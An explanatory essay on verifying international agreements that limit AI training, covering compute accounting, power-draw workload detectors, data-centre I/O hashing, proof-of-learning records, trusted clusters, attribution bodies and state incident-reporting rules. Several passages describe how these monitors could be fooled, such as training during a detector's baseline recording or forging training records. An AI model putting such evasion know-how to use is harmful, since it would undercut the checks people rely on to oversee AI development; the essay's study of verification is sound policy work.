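Rivals who can't reliably deter one another might agree to limit what they build. They would then need to verify that each party keeps the agreement. Uncertain attribution makes this harder, because a party that seems to have broken the agreement may be the victim of a thief or a saboteur.

No binding agreement of this kind is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips common in data centres. Scher and colleagues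 admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Most research on verification is about checking whether a party has complied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers three verification goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and checking that test results are genuine. None of these identifies a thief or saboteur, but the evidence gathered for them would often help.

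### A forbidden model

If inspectors find that a company's servers hold a model above the limit, the company may say that an employee stole it from another developer, or that a rival planted it to get the company punished.

Inspectors could start by checking what the company's chips had been doing. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month if each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, whereas copying a finished model takes hours at most. If inspectors can show that the company's chips were busy with other work for the whole period, the company didn't train the model on them. It may still have used hidden chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards.

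It is harder to tell whether the company acquired a model or somebody planted it. A company that wanted the model would probably have used it and left records of questions and answers, while a planted copy might sit untouched on a disk. A model fingerprint could show which earlier model the copy descends from, but the earlier model's owner would have to supply it for comparison. An owner who had trained it in secret would be admitting a violation by supplying it.

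Baker and colleagues propose checking the chips through "compute accounting", which compares the computing a company's chips did with the amount its declared work needed. Counting the hours the chips were switched on is too crude, because a chip may use anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its capacity.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took a finer measurement by clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned to recognize the permitted work, in this case answering requests and idling, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

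The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could combine readings from different chips, since a forbidden run would occupy many at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model. The method also must learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the program may learn to classify training as normal. Kimpson found that testing the program later on known training doesn't always expose the problem.

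*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables would calculate hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier would keep the hashes, while the company would keep the data and have to produce it at a secure facility when challenged. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

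These records could show whether and when the company with the forbidden model received terabytes of data from outside. They would not show a copy carried in on a drive, and Cankaya and colleagues leave physical security to others. Their device is still a design, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Even if the company did train the model, its government may not have been involved. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this by who reports the violation. A government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its silence could mean it was complicit. This rule would give governments a good reason to look for violations, but silence is weak evidence of guilt. Iran failed to notice Stuxnet for years, and a government could also miss a secret training run.

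### A failed training run

Suppose two companies have agreed to limits, and one leaves the agreement after its training run collapses because it suspects the other of sabotage. In the earlier calculation, even a crash that followed an unexplained login had only about a 4 per cent chance of being sabotage, so the company would probably be leaving over an accident.

Small risks of this kind add up. If each company has a 2 per cent chance per month of a failure suspicious enough to make it leave, the chance that the agreement survives two years is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38 per cent, even if neither company ever attacks the other. If investigators can explain nine in ten of these failures, the chance rises to 0.998⁴⁸, or about 91 per cent.

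Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that companies can keep prices high without seeing one another's sales if they respond to any suspicious fall in prices with a price war of fixed length. In their model nobody cheats, but price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls by chance. AI developers could suspend their limits on training for a fixed time after an unexplained failure. The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because a price war leaves the companies roughly where they started, while a few months without limits could give one developer a lasting lead.

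Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate particular facilities or staff, and then demand more intrusive checks. It would ask a party to switch off its chips during the investigation only in extreme cases. They also point to arms control studies that favour a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle misunderstandings.

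The commission would need a reliable record of the failed run, and proof-of-learning could provide one. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier later picks stretches of the run at random, repeats them and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. If repeating a stretch reproduces the failure, the cause probably lies in the recorded data, code or settings. If the repeat goes normally, a faulty chip or tampering outside the record is more likely. Neither result proves sabotage, because an honest mistake in the data would reproduce the failure just as poisoned data would.

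The developer has to commit to the record before a dispute begins, or it could write a convincing false one afterward. With *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific work, researchers register a single hash for all the copies saved during one pass through the data. If they later alter a copy, it no longer matches the hash.

A dishonest developer might still produce a record of training it never did, or join records from different runs. Baker and colleagues describe two main defences. The developer can start from random weights and use the data in a random order, both chosen in a way the verifier can check. The verifier can also test whether each saved copy has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a random order set in advance doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training. Verifiers also have to tolerate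 small differences in results, because hardware varies in how it rounds numbers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a way to record training with less overhead. The software summarises the weights at every update, signs the summary and adds it to a chain that reveals any later edit. It also replays a random selection of updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory.

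A mathematical proof of every update would be stronger but far slower. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about a day per update. *OVIG* (2026) also says that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models.

Cost is still an obstacle to adopting Liu and Sharma's method, since a 19 per cent delay could add as much as $57 million to a $300 million training run. They tested it only on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and mainly to make published research easier to trust. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on the trainer's own computers. That may be a reasonable assumption for a university laboratory, but a state-backed developer has more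 means to forge the output.

With a sound record of the training data, investigators could check whether it included a suspicious document, but they couldn't tell who put it there. To find out, the partner would have to search its own systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July 2026 break-in by matching evidence that each held separately. An agreement could require both sides to search their own systems after a serious failure and to let an outsider check the search.

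### Inspectors who might be spies

These checks would bring outsiders close to a developer's most valuable secrets, and governments have abused inspections before. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had spent three years placing agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons, without the UN agency's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying.

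The temptation would be greater in AI, since spies who follow a rival's progress can also steal its technology. Even inspectors who only count chips could accidentally reveal what security systems a data centre uses, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Baker and colleagues write that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for sabotage. A company whose training run failed after an inspection might therefore suspect the inspectors.

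The inspected party can tell an inspection from espionage only if it knows what the inspectors' devices can do and what information leaves the building. Baker and colleagues want all parties to use the same simple, published designs. The inspected party could take apart a random sample of the devices and physically limit how much data they send. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, an optical splitter gives the inspected company its own copy of every hash the verifier receives. These precautions are less useful against people, since an inspector can memorise a diagram. Nuclear inspectors work under escort, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

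Baker and colleagues propose using "trusted clusters" to examine secret models. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected company controls the room around them and all communication with the outside, so it can ensure that only the agreed answers leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier version of the idea, a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

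Two developers could settle a dispute over copying in such a place. Each would load its weights, the computers would test whether the models are related, and only the result would come out. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers would reveal at most 1.25 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the roughly two terabytes that a trillion-parameter model's weights take up. But a valuable algorithm might fit into a few kilobytes, so each developer also needs a say in which tests the verifier runs.

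Baker and colleagues list building a trusted cluster among the problems still unsolved. The nearest existing technology is Confidential Computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data without exposing the data to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions and related security features. A company could also load a different model from the one it uses in its service. The verifier could test for this by checking whether the loaded model reproduces answers the service gave earlier.

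Employees may know who gave an order, which none of this equipment reveals. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. They counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might talk. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, and the number of people who know about a project may fall as AI does more of the work.

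### An independent attribution body

Parties that distrust each other's evidence may want an outsider to judge it. In June 2016 Microsoft proposed an international body in which experts from governments and companies would examine major cyberattacks. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

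John Davis and colleagues at RAND proposed a different version in *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a study that Microsoft commissioned. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would consist of technical experts, academics and policy specialists. It would investigate at the victim's request and publish its findings for others to criticise. Governments would have no formal role, since people might not believe the consortium if governments controlled it. Neither proposal led to a working organisation.

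The IAEA is an imperfect model because it mainly checks whether countries have declared their nuclear material correctly and completely, and it usually knows whose facility it is inspecting. Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Independent experts can repeat such a measurement, but they may disagree about what a piece of malware implies.

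Chemical weapons are a closer comparison. In 2017 Russia blocked renewal of a joint UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The next year, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. An inspectorate can therefore name a culprit over a powerful member's objection, but it can't make the accused accept the finding. The investigators in Syria's case also had soil samples, munition fragments and a short list of forces with aircraft in the area.

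The main objection to an attribution body is that states won't share their intelligence with it. RAND's consortium would gain independence by excluding governments but lose access to some of the best evidence.

The IAEA's history suggests that states will share intelligence with an international body when it hurts an adversary. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Its November 2011 report on Iran's nuclear programme used information from more than ten member states, though Iran called some of the documents forgeries. States have less reason to share evidence that would clear an adversary or embarrass an ally, so an attribution body could get a misleading picture even if every document it received were genuine.

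Scher and colleagues' draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so that it doesn't depend on a neutral judge. Other countries would then have to decide whom to believe. A neutral body could still replay training records, compare models in a trusted cluster and apply one scale of confidence to every case. None of this requires secret intelligence, but the body would need a right of access. The outside investigators who examined OpenAI's agents had access only because OpenAI invited them.

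### What developers share now

AI developers already exchange some evidence. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had given other developers technical indicators from the distillation campaigns.

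A victim that shares an indicator may reveal that it has suffered a breach, and a competitor could use the news to win over the victim's customers. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness. They want the sharing to include the government, which could pass on classified warnings.

Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing indicators than companies sometimes fear. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. A 2015 law added an explicit exemption for such exchanges, though Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it for short periods.

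An agreement to slow down is much riskier. Competitors that jointly delay a product may be acting as a cartel, whatever their reasons. To verify the agreement, they would also want to know each other's computing use, training plans and release dates, the kind of information antitrust authorities least want competitors to exchange. They could reduce that problem by having an outside verifier tell them only whether each party had complied. If governments required the agreement, the companies would largely avoid the cartel problem.

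### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Companies also have to report some incidents to the authorities, but the rules cover fewer thefts than one might expect:

| Rule | Thefts and intrusions covered | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, or alteration or copying of, a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
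| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, as applied through its code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including copying of its weights | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

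Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) sets out California's definition, whose condition about death or injury excludes most of the cases that would matter to rivals. A spy who copies a model's weights and quietly runs them elsewhere injures nobody, so the developer would have no duty to report the theft itself. Distillation and the theft of training methods don't involve access to the weights. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's deadline shortens to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority such as the police.

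New York nearly adopted a broader rule, which the National Law Review describes. It would have required developers to report theft of weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The amended act uses California's narrower definition but keeps the shorter deadline, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days.

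The reports would do little to identify a culprit. According to CounselStack for California and IRMI for New York, the official forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither form, as they describe it, includes indicators of compromise or a suspected operator. California's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state may pass them to the federal government or other state agencies, but other developers have no right to see them.

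The EU's rule is the broadest on theft, but the part about model weights comes from a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and defines these by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Meta declined to sign the code. Developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the act, and could argue that a theft of weights with no visible harm isn't a serious incident.

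OpenAI's 2023 breach would probably have escaped all three rules, because the hacker took discussions of its technology and never reached the models.
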